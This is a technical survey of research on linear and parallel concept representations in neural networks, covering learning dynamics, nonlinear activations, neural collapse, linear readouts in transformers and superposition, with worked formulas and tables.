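With ε = 0.01, the times for the three strengths are 2.1, 3.0 and 4.6. The network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon, and for a while the two animals have almost the same representation. The stronger modes are learned first because the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrix as a factor, so each mode grows in proportion to its current size, at an exponential rate that is higher for stronger modes. In a network with only one matrix, every mode reaches half its final size at the same time.

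Karkada and colleagues found that modes also grow one after another in word vectors. A concept's direction can therefore be consistent while the network has learned only the strongest modes, then become less consistent as it learns weaker ones.

### Shape, colour and their interaction

Yang and colleagues apply this approach to two binary concepts, shape and colour. Any list of four vectors, one for each combination, is a sum of a constant vector and three components that change sign as follows:

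| Object | Shape | Colour | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| red circle | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| blue square | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| blue circle | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The interaction column is the product of the other two, a pattern also known as exclusive-or, or XOR. Let S be the vector for shape and I the vector for the interaction. The difference between square and circle is then 2(S + I) for red objects and 2(S − I) for blue ones, so only the interaction can make the two differ. If S and I are perpendicular, the parallelism is

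α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖I‖²/‖S‖².

The product columns in the earlier tables for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" are interactions of this kind. In the table for all eight contexts, the gender coordinate was 0.66 and the product was 0.5, so ν is 0.57 and the formula gives a parallelism of 0.27, the same value found there.

The formula applies to the network's inputs, its hidden representation and its targets, which are the outputs the network is trained to produce. Suppose that in the inputs the interaction is half as long as the shape component, so νₓ is 0.25 and the inputs have a parallelism of 0.6. Suppose also that each target is a list of three numbers giving the shape, the colour and 0.2 times the interaction. Then ν_y is 0.04 and the targets have a parallelism of 0.92.

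### Why parallelism rises and then falls

Yang and colleagues train a linear network on squared error, with a small penalty on the size of its last matrix, the readout. They assume that the readout is always the best one for the current hidden representation. Let a be the squared size of one component in that representation, multiplied by a constant that depends on the penalty. It then changes at the rate

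da/dt = k · a/(1 + a)²,

where k is proportional to the component's strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. While a is small, it grows exponentially, like e^(kt). Once it is large, the readout already predicts that part of the targets well, little error remains to drive learning, and a grows only like √(2kt).

In the example, k for the interaction is νₓν_y = 0.01 times k for shape. Early in training, shape therefore grows much faster and ν falls towards zero. Later the interaction catches up, but only until the ratio of the two sizes is the square root of the ratio of their k values. The final parallelism is therefore

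α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

which here is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82.

The following values come from solving the equation with k = 1 and a starting size of 0.01 for shape. The two components start with the same ratio as in the inputs, 0.25, which a wide layer with random weights roughly preserves.

| Time | Parallelism |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |
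| 10,000 | 0.85 |
| limit | 0.82 |

By time 100, the network has removed 92 per cent of its error on the shape part of the targets but less than 1 per cent of its error on the interaction. Someone who stopped training there would conclude that shape had a perfectly consistent direction.

The starting size determines how high parallelism peaks, but doesn't affect its final value. If shape starts at 1 instead of 0.01, the peak is 0.93, and if it starts at 10, the peak is 0.84. A smaller start also makes the near-perfect stage last longer. In the example, each further tenfold reduction adds roughly 250 to 300 units to the time spent above 0.95. So with very small initial weights, near-perfect parallelism can outlast any realistic training run, even if it is temporary in theory.

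If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the final parallelism is exactly 1. Targets that give only shape and colour meet this condition, and for them the formula agrees with a proof by Wang, Johnston and Fusi about the best possible solutions. Yang and colleagues point out that the targets in next-word prediction are samples from a distribution, so their interaction may not be negligible.

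The assumption about the readout matters most for the early peak. Yang and colleagues compared training with an optimal readout to ordinary training, in which both matrices learn at the same rate and the readout starts at zero. Parallelism peaked early with the optimal readout but followed a different course in ordinary training, and the two runs became similar only later. The formula for the final value is therefore better supported than the predicted height and timing of the peak.

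### More layers

The theory extends to linear networks with L hidden layers, provided that all layers amplify a given component equally. At the end of training, hidden layer ℓ then has

ν = νₓ^(1 − ℓ/(L+1)) · ν_y^(ℓ/(L+1)).

On a logarithmic scale, the hidden layers are evenly spaced between the inputs and the targets. In the example with three hidden layers, parallelism rises from 0.60 in the inputs to 0.73, 0.82 and 0.88 in the hidden layers and 0.92 in the targets. With a single hidden layer, it reached only 0.82 in that layer. Adding layers raises the parallelism of the last hidden layer here only because the targets are more parallel than the inputs. If the targets were less parallel than the inputs, adding layers would lower it.

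### What nonlinear functions do

ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron that adds shape and colour might receive 2 for a red square, 0 for a red circle or a blue square, and −2 for a blue circle. Changing the shape changes this sum by 2 for both colours. After ReLU the four values are 2, 0, 0 and 0, which creates an interaction between shape and colour, because shape still makes a difference of 2 for red objects but none for blue ones.

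Yang and colleagues prove a general version, which they call the attenuation law. In an infinitely wide layer whose values before the nonlinear function follow a normal distribution, the function multiplies the parallelism by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, and the S-shaped function erf. If shape and colour are equally strong and the four vectors average to zero, ReLU reduces a parallelism of 1 to 0.47 and a parallelism of 0.6 to 0.32. The next matrix can restore some of the lost parallelism by giving the interaction less weight.

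Nonlinear activation functions also change what the network learns. With erf, the final parallelism, measured before the activation function is applied, is close to the linear prediction, but with ReLU it depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. If the targets contain only shape and colour, in equal strength, a linear network reaches a parallelism of 1 whatever the inputs are, while a ReLU network reaches 1 only if νₓ is at most 1. The ReLU network's final parallelism is 0 at a νₓ of about 3.5 and approaches −1 as νₓ grows further. At −1, the direction for "square" in red objects is the direction for "circle" in blue ones.

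This could explain why Matteo Alleman and colleagues found in experiments that networks with the S-shaped function tanh often have more parallel representations than those with ReLU. Yang and colleagues also conjecture that ReLU-like functions suit next-word prediction because its targets are noisy while its inputs are well structured.

### Tests in larger networks

Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets, which are image networks whose blocks add their output to their input, on pictures of red or blue cubes and spheres. The object's size and orientation and the colours of the floor and walls varied at random. Most of the theory's assumptions do not hold for these networks, because they have several nonlinear layers, their readout is trained with the other layers, and the optimiser is a variant of Adam.

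Results matched the direction of three predictions, each tested with 20 training runs per setting. When the variance of the initial weights rose from 0.03 to 30, the highest parallelism reached during training fell. When the number of blocks rose from two to eight, the final parallelism rose. In the eight-block networks, later blocks had higher parallelism than earlier ones.

However, Yang and colleagues trained the networks on artificial targets to which they had added an interaction. For the network whose parallelism levelled off well below 1, ν_y was 0.125, so even the targets had a parallelism of only 0.78. The low plateau is therefore less surprising, and it is weak evidence about networks trained on ordinary labels.

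Yang and colleagues tested the attenuation law in two trained transformers by removing the nonlinear function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, from one block at a time. They replaced it with a function that leaves its input unchanged or, in blocks that multiply GELU's output by other values, with a linear version. They then ran the model again and measured the residual stream just after the changed block. In DINOv3, an image model with 24 blocks, replacing GELU either raised parallelism for shape or left it the same at every layer. Parallelism was also higher in later layers of the unmodified model.

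The language model was Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, and the concepts were 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish. For each language pair, Yang and colleagues took 80 word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre", and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of word differences. They changed only the model's final block.

| Gemma 4, average over 18 concepts | Original | GELU removed |
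|---|---|---|
| Parallelism | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

Parallelism rose for all 18 concepts. Probe accuracy held or improved for 17 and fell only for French and Spanish, from 85.0 to 83.8 per cent. Each probe had 80 test words, so this drop amounts to one word. The average improvement in accuracy is also less than one word per concept. The rise in parallelism is the stronger result because it is consistent across all the concepts.

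The result of removing GELU doesn't fully confirm the law, which concerns a layer's values immediately before and after the activation function. The residual stream also contains the output of all earlier blocks, and removing GELU changes the size of what the block adds to it. A useful control would change the block's output by a similar amount without removing a nonlinearity.

Yang and colleagues also tested the prediction about depth using recordings from the macaque visual system. They compared area V4 with the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of processing. They used boats, tables, fruits and animals to define two concepts, whether something is natural and whether it has limbs. For both concepts, parallelism was about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex. This matches the theory, although nobody knows whether the brain learns in a way that resembles the theory's equations.

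The exact solutions also require data with only two concepts, equally many examples of each combination, and inner products that all stay the same when red is swapped with blue or square with circle. Language has many correlated concepts, and language models train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. For nonlinear networks, the theory of how parallelism changes during training covers only those with one hidden layer.

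### When every text has its own next word

When each combination has its own label, with nothing to mark "red square" and "red circle" as related, the targets are four perpendicular vectors, so ν_y is 1 and their parallelism is 0. With νₓ = 0.25 and the same small start as before, the equations show parallelism in a linear network with one hidden layer rising from 0.6 to 0.97 during training and then falling to 0.33. With three hidden layers, the final value is 0.17.

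In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described the end point of such training for image classifiers, which they called neural collapse. If the classes are equally common and training continues long after the classifier stops making errors, all examples of a class converge to one embedding, and the class embeddings end up equally far apart. Cars are then as far from trucks as from dogs. With four classes, the embeddings form the tetrahedron described earlier.

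Language models face a similar situation, because most long passages have only one next word in the training text. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines why the models still represent similar passages similarly. The researchers trained transformers of several sizes on three artificial languages in which every context is unique and has one correct next token.

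The simplest language has two colours and four shapes. A context consists of an identification number and two words, such as "768 DARK_RED SMALL_CIRCLE", and the correct answer is the single token "RED_CIRCLE". The general concept "red" appears in the input only as one of three shades, and the eight answer tokens have no parts in common. During training, Zhao and colleagues compared the inner products of all 800 embeddings with two predictions. One is the number of attributes that two contexts share, and the other is neural collapse, which depends only on whether their answers are the same.

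After 30 passes through the data, the largest model's embeddings were arranged by shared attributes. By 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened and the embeddings had moved towards collapse. For some models, the correlation between the embeddings' inner products and the number of shared attributes peaked close to 1. A perfect correlation would mean a parallelism of 1 for both shape and colour, because the inner products would then contain no interaction. Complete collapse would mean a parallelism of 0. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions can't have produced the early structure.

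The second language has short sentences in which the subject's and verb's categories together determine the object, and some categories are much more common than others. Its embeddings also followed the shared categories early in training and later lost much, but not all, of that structure. In the third language, brackets mark a nested grammar, and a word's position in the tree determines whether its category matters for the answer. The category structure peaked later in this language, and models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of it than wider models did.

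A much simpler model behaves the same way on the first language. It adds one vector per input token, rescales the sum to length 1 and multiplies it by a matrix to score the answers. "DARK_RED" and "LIGHT_RED" occur with the same four answers, so gradient descent moves their vectors in similar directions from the start. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the starting weights, the first step of training shifts the embeddings towards the arrangement by shared attributes. They also prove that the collapsed arrangement is the best possible solution. Without the rescaling, the model converges to an arrangement by attributes.

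Concept directions formed even though no two concept combinations have the same answer, which supports the earlier suspicion that shared weights matter. The result also conflicts with a simple reading of the max-margin account, in which longer training should always make concept differences more parallel.

It is less clear which stage a large language model has reached when its training stops. The artificial models were trained on the same few hundred or thousand contexts up to 10,000 times, whereas developers typically train a language model on most of its text about once. A language model might therefore never leave the early stage, but Zhao and colleagues say that fresh data could change both the theory and the results. They also point out that the first few words of a text do recur with different continuations. These short contexts could help create the structure by meaning, or they could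 be too small a share of the training data to matter.

### Alignment in hidden layers

Collapse occurs mainly in the last layer. In the transformers Zhao and colleagues studied, the arrangement by answer was generally strongest near the output, while the arrangement by attributes could remain visible in earlier and middle layers.

In 2024, Liu Ziyin and colleagues proposed the canonical representation hypothesis, a general rule for hidden layers. Under this hypothesis, the activations that enter and leave a layer, the layer's weights, and the gradients with respect to those activations all come to vary along the same directions and in the same proportions. For example, if W is the weight matrix applied to the activations h, the average of hhᵀ becomes proportional to WᵀW. They attribute this to a balance between gradient noise and a penalty on large weights. When the balance fails, they expect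 power laws to relate the three quantities instead of simple proportions.

The hypothesis isn't about concepts, so it doesn't directly predict whether their directions become parallel. But it would imply that activations vary little along directions that don't affect the next matrix's output. Whether concept differences align would then depend on what later layers use. If those layers used shape and colour but not their interaction, the interaction would shrink and the concept differences would become more parallel.

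## Why layers that read linearly favour linear features

Each part of a transformer that reads from the residual stream starts by multiplying it by a matrix, so it can use a concept immediately if the concept lies along a direction. Other ways of storing the concept require extra computation first. This argument applies to every layer of a transformer, while the theories about how training unfolds cover only simple networks and the log-odds theorems cover only the last step of a language model.

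### What each part does first

Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. An attention layer has several heads, each of which multiplies the activations h at a position by three matrices to get a query W_Q h, a key W_K h and a value W_V h (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2024). The inner product of one position's query and another position's key determines how much of the second position's value the head copies to the first.

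An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum w·h + b and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The unembedding is a matrix with one row g(y) for each token.

Suppose the concept "plural" lies along a direction d of length 1, so that h = c·d + r, where c is 1 for plural words and −1 for singular ones, and r is perpendicular to d. A neuron with weights w = d then receives exactly c as its input. Similarly, if d is a row of the matrix that computes a query, key or value, one entry of the resulting vector is c. Any number of heads and neurons can read c this way at the same time.

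Each layer's output also favours linear directions. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so any concept that a single neuron detects automatically gets a direction.

### What other codes cost

Now suppose the model instead uses two coordinates of the residual stream, p and q, to store whether a word is plural.

In an XOR code, p and q are each 1 or −1, and the word is plural if they are equal. The two plural points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and any weighted sum of p and q averages to zero over them. It also averages to zero over the two singular points, so no threshold can separate plural from singular. One ReLU neuron solves the problem, because

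2·ReLU(p + q) − (p + q) − 1

is 1 when p and q are equal and −1 when they differ. A later layer can get the p + q outside the ReLU directly from the residual stream.

In a radius code, the vector (p, q) has length 2 for plural words and length 1 for singular ones, and its angle varies for unrelated reasons. The sum |p| + |q| separates the two, because it is at least 2 for plural words and at most 1.41 for singular ones. Since |p| = 2·ReLU(p) − p, a linear readout can compute this sum from p, q and two neurons. One neuron isn't enough, because its output is constant along the line through the origin perpendicular to its weights. Opposite points on that line therefore have the same average readout whether the word is singular or plural, so no threshold can separate the two. Approximating the length itself takes more neurons. A scaled sum of neurons whose weights point in evenly spaced directions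 is within 7 per cent of the length with three neurons and within 2.5 per cent with five.

| How the model stores the concept | Extra neurons before a linear reader can use it |
|---|---|
| Direction | 0 |
| XOR of two coordinates | 1 |
| Radius, two possible lengths | 2 |
| Radius, any length, to within 2.5% | 5 |

The extra neurons also add a delay. They belong to an MLP, which comes after the attention layer in its block, so attention can't use their result until the next block.

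Decoding one nonlinear concept takes only a small share of a model's neurons. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and small recurrent networks sometimes learn magnitude codes. The number of neurons needed becomes a serious constraint only if a model has to decode thousands of such concepts. Attention can even evaluate some XORs without any neurons, because it multiplies queries by keys. If one position's query contains p and another position's key contains q, their product is 1 when the two are equal and −1 when they differ. But this product only affects which positions the head attends to.

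When an MLP decodes a nonlinear code, its neurons write the answer back to the residual stream along a direction. Later layers can then read the answer linearly, although the original code may still be there. So the argument predicts a linear copy of a useful concept, but it doesn't rule out nonlinear copies.

### Where the argument comes from

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, points out that linear functions account for most of a neural network's computation, and it lists three benefits of linear representations. A neuron that compares its input with a template responds more strongly to better matches, so it naturally represents a feature as a strength along a direction. A neuron in the next layer can then select that feature in one step. What the network learns about a direction in one context may also carry over to others, so it needs less data. Lee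 and colleagues credit the idea to a 2023 note by Tom Henighan and Chris Olah of Anthropic's interpretability team, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a network with several layers can store information nonlinearly and retrieve it, but their intuition is that this is generally inefficient.

In the 2024 notes, Olah argues that the 2022 definition of a linear representation mixed up the claim that each feature is a single direction with the claim that features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling. He considers the second claim more important. A circle representing the days of the week can satisfy the second claim without satisfying the first. Each day has its own direction, but all seven directions lie in the same plane.

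Olah also considers requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise, but he isn't sure how to formalise this or whether it belongs in the definition. This requirement matters for layers that read linearly, and addition and scaling don't guarantee it. If seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so a neuron that reads along the Tuesday direction also receives 62 per cent of its full signal on Wednesday. He suspects that models may therefore arrange such features in more complicated shapes than a circle, to keep neighbouring points further apart.

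### How a weight penalty makes differences parallel

A linear reader needs a concept to be decodable, but it doesn't need parallel concept differences, as the earlier example with red and blue shapes showed. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026) make the same point with handwritten digits in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*. A network that labels each digit as odd or even and as small or large could place the four groups at the corners of a square or a tetrahedron. A linear reader can recover both labels from either arrangement, but only the square has parallel concept differences.

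They prove that a penalty on large weights can determine which of these arrangements minimises the loss. Their network has one hidden layer and learns to output several yes-or-no labels for each input. Its loss is the squared error plus a small multiple of the sum of all squared weights and biases. Under conditions described below, at every global minimum of this loss, the inner product of two inputs' hidden activations is proportional to the number of labels they share. This implies a parallelism of 1 for every label.

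To see where the saving comes from, consider a network with four possible inputs: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Their vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The network has to output colour and shape, each as 1 or −1. It could have one neuron each for red, blue, square and circle, or one for each of the four combinations. The table gives the smallest sum of squared weights and biases that lets each arrangement produce exactly the right outputs.

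| What the hidden neurons detect | Sum of squares | Without biases | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | 8.76 | 11.31 | 1 |
| Each combination | 10.12 | 11.31 | 0 |

With a neuron for each colour and shape, every output needs only two weights, such as a positive one from "red" and a negative one from "blue", compared with four if there is a neuron for each combination. But the neurons for colours and shapes need larger input weights, since each responds to two inputs, and in a network without biases the two effects cancel exactly. Biases favour the neurons for colours and shapes, because they help more when a neuron responds to half of the inputs than when it responds to a quarter. The preference for parallel differences can therefore depend on quite small details of the architecture.

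The theorem has several conditions:

- The labels are the concepts themselves, and every combination of labels is equally common.
- The inputs are uncorrelated, or they already vary at least as much along the labels as along anything else.
- The hidden layer has at least two ReLU neurons per label.
- Training reaches a global minimum.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to other nonlinear functions, including tanh, in the limit of a very wide hidden layer. The parallelism is the same, but tanh neurons generally respond to mixtures of labels, whereas each ReLU neuron responds to one value of one label.

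The condition on the inputs matches what Yang and colleagues found for ReLU networks, which reached a parallelism of 1 only if the interaction in the inputs was no stronger than the concept. In Wang and colleagues' simulations the parallelism approached 1, although the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent finds a global minimum.

The result is weaker for deeper networks. Wang and colleagues prove that, with uncorrelated inputs, there is a strict local minimum in which every hidden layer has parallel differences. Another solution could still have a lower loss.

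The condition on labels is the hardest to transfer to language models. If "red square" were a single label with no connection to "red circle", the theorem wouldn't apply, and the network could end up with the tetrahedron. A next token is a single label of this kind. But many choices between tokens depend mainly on one concept, such as number for "is" or "are" and gender for "he" or "she". In this respect, next-token prediction resembles training on many tasks at once.

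### What success at many tasks implies

In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (2024), Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel ask what a network must represent to perform many tasks optimally. The network receives t noisy measurements of D hidden numbers, after a fixed nonlinear function has scrambled them. It answers N yes-or-no questions, each about whether a weighted sum c·x of the hidden numbers x exceeds a threshold b. An optimal network gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question.

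Let μ be the average of the measurements before scrambling, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let each list of weights c have length 1. The correct probability is then

Φ((c·μ − b)·√t/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Inverting Φ gives the distance from μ to the question's boundary. The distances to D boundaries that face in independent directions determine μ, just as the distances to two walls determine a position in a room. The network's answers therefore contain all of μ if there are at least D suitable questions.

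For μ to be linearly decodable from the hidden activations, the network must also compute each answer by applying a function such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to a weighted sum z of the activations. This function has nearly the same shape as Φ, so inverting Φ almost undoes it and leaves an approximately linear formula for μ. The approximation is good near the boundary but gets worse farther away. The formula gives 0.98 for a point one standard deviation from the boundary, 2.2 for two and 3.9 for three.

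The proof thus assumes a linear readout and derives what must be true if its answers are correct. If an MLP computed the answers from the activations instead, μ would still have to be recoverable from the activations, but not necessarily by a linear function. In a language model, the reasoning would apply at the same point as the softmax identity, which also recovers a weighted sum from a probability.

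The theorem requires noise. Without it, every correct probability is 0 or 1 and contains no information about distance. Vafidis and colleagues found that a recurrent network (one that processes its input step by step) didn't form a continuous map of the hidden numbers when trained without noise. More noise during training led to better generalisation, even though the network made more mistakes on its training tasks. The same effect may help language models, because the next word is usually uncertain.

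In the main experiment, the recurrent networks had two hidden numbers to represent. A linear decoder fitted on all four quadrants predicted them with a median r² of 0.97 across five networks, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A decoder fitted on three quadrants and tested on the fourth had a median of 0.96. Long short-term memory networks (an older recurrent design) and transformers based on GPT-2 gave similar results.

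The theorem's most specific prediction, about the number of questions, held up well. Decoding was poor when there were fewer questions than hidden numbers. With at least as many questions, decoding was nearly perfect for the transformers, but it improved more gradually for the recurrent networks when there were many hidden numbers. The theorem also allows for imperfect answers. If the errors are independent and average to zero, their effect on the estimate of μ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

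Vafidis and colleagues call a representation "abstract" if it encodes each hidden number linearly, so that a linear decoder can recover it. This is a weaker property than parallelism. Suppose the activations are (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). A decoder with weights (1, 0, 0) recovers x₁ perfectly, and it could learn those weights from three quadrants. But changing x₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the activations by (1, 0, 0.5) when x₂ is 0.5 and by (1, 0, −0.5) when x₂ is −0.5. The cosine similarity between these changes is 0.6, whereas parallel changes would give 1. The excellent result on the fourth quadrant therefore doesn't establish that concept differences are parallel.

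Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, give a version of this argument for concepts with separate categories, such as colours. In their tasks, the correct answer is exactly 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for some weighted sum z of the categories, so optimal answers make the categories exactly decodable. They then constrain the last hidden layer so that one neuron wins in each group, and prove that each neuron must represent a single category. Optimal answers alone don't guarantee this. Networks with such a layer are hard to train to optimal answers, and in a test with 30 tasks only three of five training runs solved the tasks perfectly.

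### Learning from few examples

A later layer also has to learn which weights to use, and parallel differences can make this easier. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024), Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung study a linear readout trained on a limited number of labelled examples. Its weights are the difference between the two classes' average activations. They calculate its average error over all tasks that divide the same hidden variables with a flat boundary. In their simplified model, the code with the lowest average error represents independent variables along perpendicular directions.

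With few examples, the best code gives less of the activations' variation to variables that reveal little about the labels, and it gives them more as the number of examples grows. If the variables' directions overlap, or noise lies along them, some error remains however many examples the reader is trained on.

This makes precise one benefit that Elhage and colleagues list, which is that a later layer that learns a concept in a few contexts can use it in others. But the rule for setting the weights is very simple, and gradient descent could compensate for overlapping directions. The advantage should be greatest for concepts that later layers have to learn from few examples.

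Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) make a stronger claim about combinations that a model has never seen, such as a blue square after training only on red squares and blue circles. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, they set out three requirements for generalising to such combinations and prove that a model can meet them only if each representation is a sum of one component per concept, with different concepts' components perpendicular. *Necessary Conditions for Compositional Generalization of Embedding Models* contains a closely related result, whose assumptions include a linear classifier that reads the representation.

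Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee such an exact structure. If red and blue objects form tight clusters, a shape probe fitted on red objects classifies blue ones correctly with an adjusted threshold, at any parallelism above zero. The proof therefore needs a stronger condition than accuracy. It also doesn't explain why training produces a model that generalises.

The experiments partly support this. Uselis and colleagues found that the representations in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO are partly sums of nearly perpendicular components, and that models with more of this structure do better on unseen combinations. This correlation doesn't show which causes the other, or whether better training data causes both. In an earlier paper, *Beyond Decodability* (2025), they reported that image networks trained from scratch often have linearly decodable concepts without the additive structure.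 The structure appeared only when the training data were diverse, so a linear reader was evidently not enough to produce parallel differences in those networks.

### Normalisation

Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each part reads it, which complicates the claim that the parts read linearly. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which is a linear operation, and then divides by their standard deviation, which is nonlinear. In Anthropic's formulas, layer normalisation comes before the query, key and value matrices and again before the unembedding.

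Normalisation divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so the strength of a reading depends on what else the vector contains. Suppose "plural" contributes 2 along its direction. A later layer reads 2 if the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if other features raise it to 2. The division scales all the readings at a position by the same factor, so their signs and ratios stay the same, and the layer can still read the concept along the same direction. But normalisation would erase a concept stored in the overall length of the residual stream vector.

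### Which concepts should become linear

The informal argument is that useful features should have directions, but this leaves open which features those are. Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation counts as linear depends on which features one has in mind. For example, if a network encodes "plural" as the XOR of two binary features, p and q, the code is linear for p and q but not for "plural".

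The network trained on Othello games is a real example. Earlier work had suggested that it represented the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that it represents "my colour" against "opponent's colour" linearly, and that adding vectors could control its behaviour. Black stones are "mine" when black is to move and "the opponent's" when white is to move. A stone's colour is therefore an XOR of whether the stone is mine and whose turn it is, which explains why linear probes for colour did badly.

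What later layers compute can explain why the network represents stones as "mine" and "the opponent's" rather than black and white. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's stones, and this rule is the same for both players. A layer that reads "mine" and "the opponent's" can apply the rule directly, whereas a layer that reads black and white would first have to combine each stone's colour with whose turn it is, which takes about one extra neuron for each of the 64 squares.

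The argument can therefore make specific predictions if we know what later layers compute. We can work this out for Othello from the rules of the game, but for language we would usually have to study the model itself. If our only evidence that a layer uses a concept is that a linear probe can find it there, the argument is circular.

### Predictions for hidden layers

According to the linear-reader argument, a concept should have a direction by the time a later part of the model uses it. Before that, the model could store the concept in any form, and after its last use nothing would preserve the direction. Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers, which fits this pattern. The same result would also occur if the model hadn't finished computing the concepts in earlier layers.

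Concepts that many layers use, starting early in the network, should be the most reliably linear, because an MLP can decode a nonlinear code once and share the result, but only with later layers. Parallelism should depend more on how varied those uses are than on how many there are. For example, a layer that reads gender only in sentences about royalty can work even if gender has a different direction in sentences about actors.

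Changing how layers read activations would be a more direct test. Suppose each hidden layer computed distances between activations and stored points instead of weighted sums, while the final unembedding stayed linear. If linear reading is why hidden layers represent concepts as directions, those representations should become less linear. The log-odds explanation gives no reason to expect the embeddings at the last step to change.

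## What superposition adds and what it assumes

A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. A language model encodes information about far more people, places and words than that, so if every concept that later layers use needs a direction, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Superposition fits the extra concepts in by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

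### How many directions fit

In d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is rarely much larger than its typical size of 1/√d. The probability that the cosine exceeds e in size is at most 2·exp(−de²/2). N random directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above e is less than N²·exp(−de²/2). If N is no larger than

exp(de²/4),

this expected number is below 1, so at least one arrangement of N directions keeps every cosine below e.

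With d = 4,096 and e = 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions. Doubling the width d squares that number, to about 780 million. The result also depends heavily on the tolerance e. Raising e to 0.2 gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions, while lowering it to 0.05 gives only 13, which is useless because the space already has 4,096 perpendicular directions.

Placing directions carefully can lower the largest cosine between them, but it can't lower the typical one by much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a classical lower bound on the sum of all squared cosines. For 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound implies that the typical cosine (the square root of the average squared cosine) is at least 0.014, compared with 0.016 for random directions.

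### What interference costs

When a later layer reads a feature along its direction, every other active feature adds its cosine with that direction to the reading. If k other features are equally active and the cosines have random signs, these contributions partly cancel, leaving noise of about √(k/d).

Suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions stores 28,000 features along random directions, and a feature counts as present if its reading exceeds 0.5. An active feature contributes 1 to its own reading.

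| Active features | Noise | Absent features that read as present |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 19 |
| 400 | 0.31 | about 1,500 |

The number of features active at once therefore matters much more than the number stored. With 40 active features, the model could store a million features and still average about 0.2 such errors per input.

These figures are averages, and an unlucky combination of features can cause far more interference. If 40 active features all had a cosine of 0.1 with the same direction, they would add 4 to its reading. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 proof by Garg and colleagues that a single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as fast as k² to be accurate for every combination of k features. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of features that could have produced the activations, needs a width of only about k·log(n/k) for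 n stored features, but a transformer layer has no such search built in. If rare failures are acceptable, a linear readout with a threshold can avoid the near-quadratic growth in width, because d only has to grow in proportion to k to keep √(k/d) constant.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of n features x into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Each feature is zero with a probability called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes h = Wx and reconstructs the list as

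x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b is a list of adjustable biases. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and Wᵀ reads each feature along its own direction. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error multiplied by a number that stands for the feature's importance.

In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. Let W = (1, −1), with no bias. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then h = 1 and the two readings are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. The same holds if only the second is active. If both are active with value 1, then h = 0 and the network reconstructs neither.

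Sharing therefore fails only when both features are active. The alternative is to keep the first feature and always guess the average value of the second. If each feature is independently 1 with a probability of 5 per cent and 0 otherwise, and the first has an importance of 1, the weighted errors are:

| Importance of the second feature | Error if dropped | Error if shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.0050 |
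| 0.1 | 0.0048 | 0.0028 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |

If a second feature has importance I of at most 1, having it share a dimension with the first is better than dropping it when the probability that a feature is active is below I/(1 + 2I). This cutoff is one third when the features are equally important and about 1 per cent when the second has an importance of 0.01. If the second feature is much more important than the first, the dimension represents only the second. Elhage and colleagues found all three outcomes in trained networks, with sharp boundaries between them.

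Without the ReLU, sharing a dimension never helps, because the −1 counts as an error whenever one feature is active alone. In their experiments, linear networks kept only the most important features, one per dimension. Shi and colleagues also point out that the best linear decoder for the shared dimension explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore do badly on a feature that the next layer recovers almost perfectly with a ReLU.

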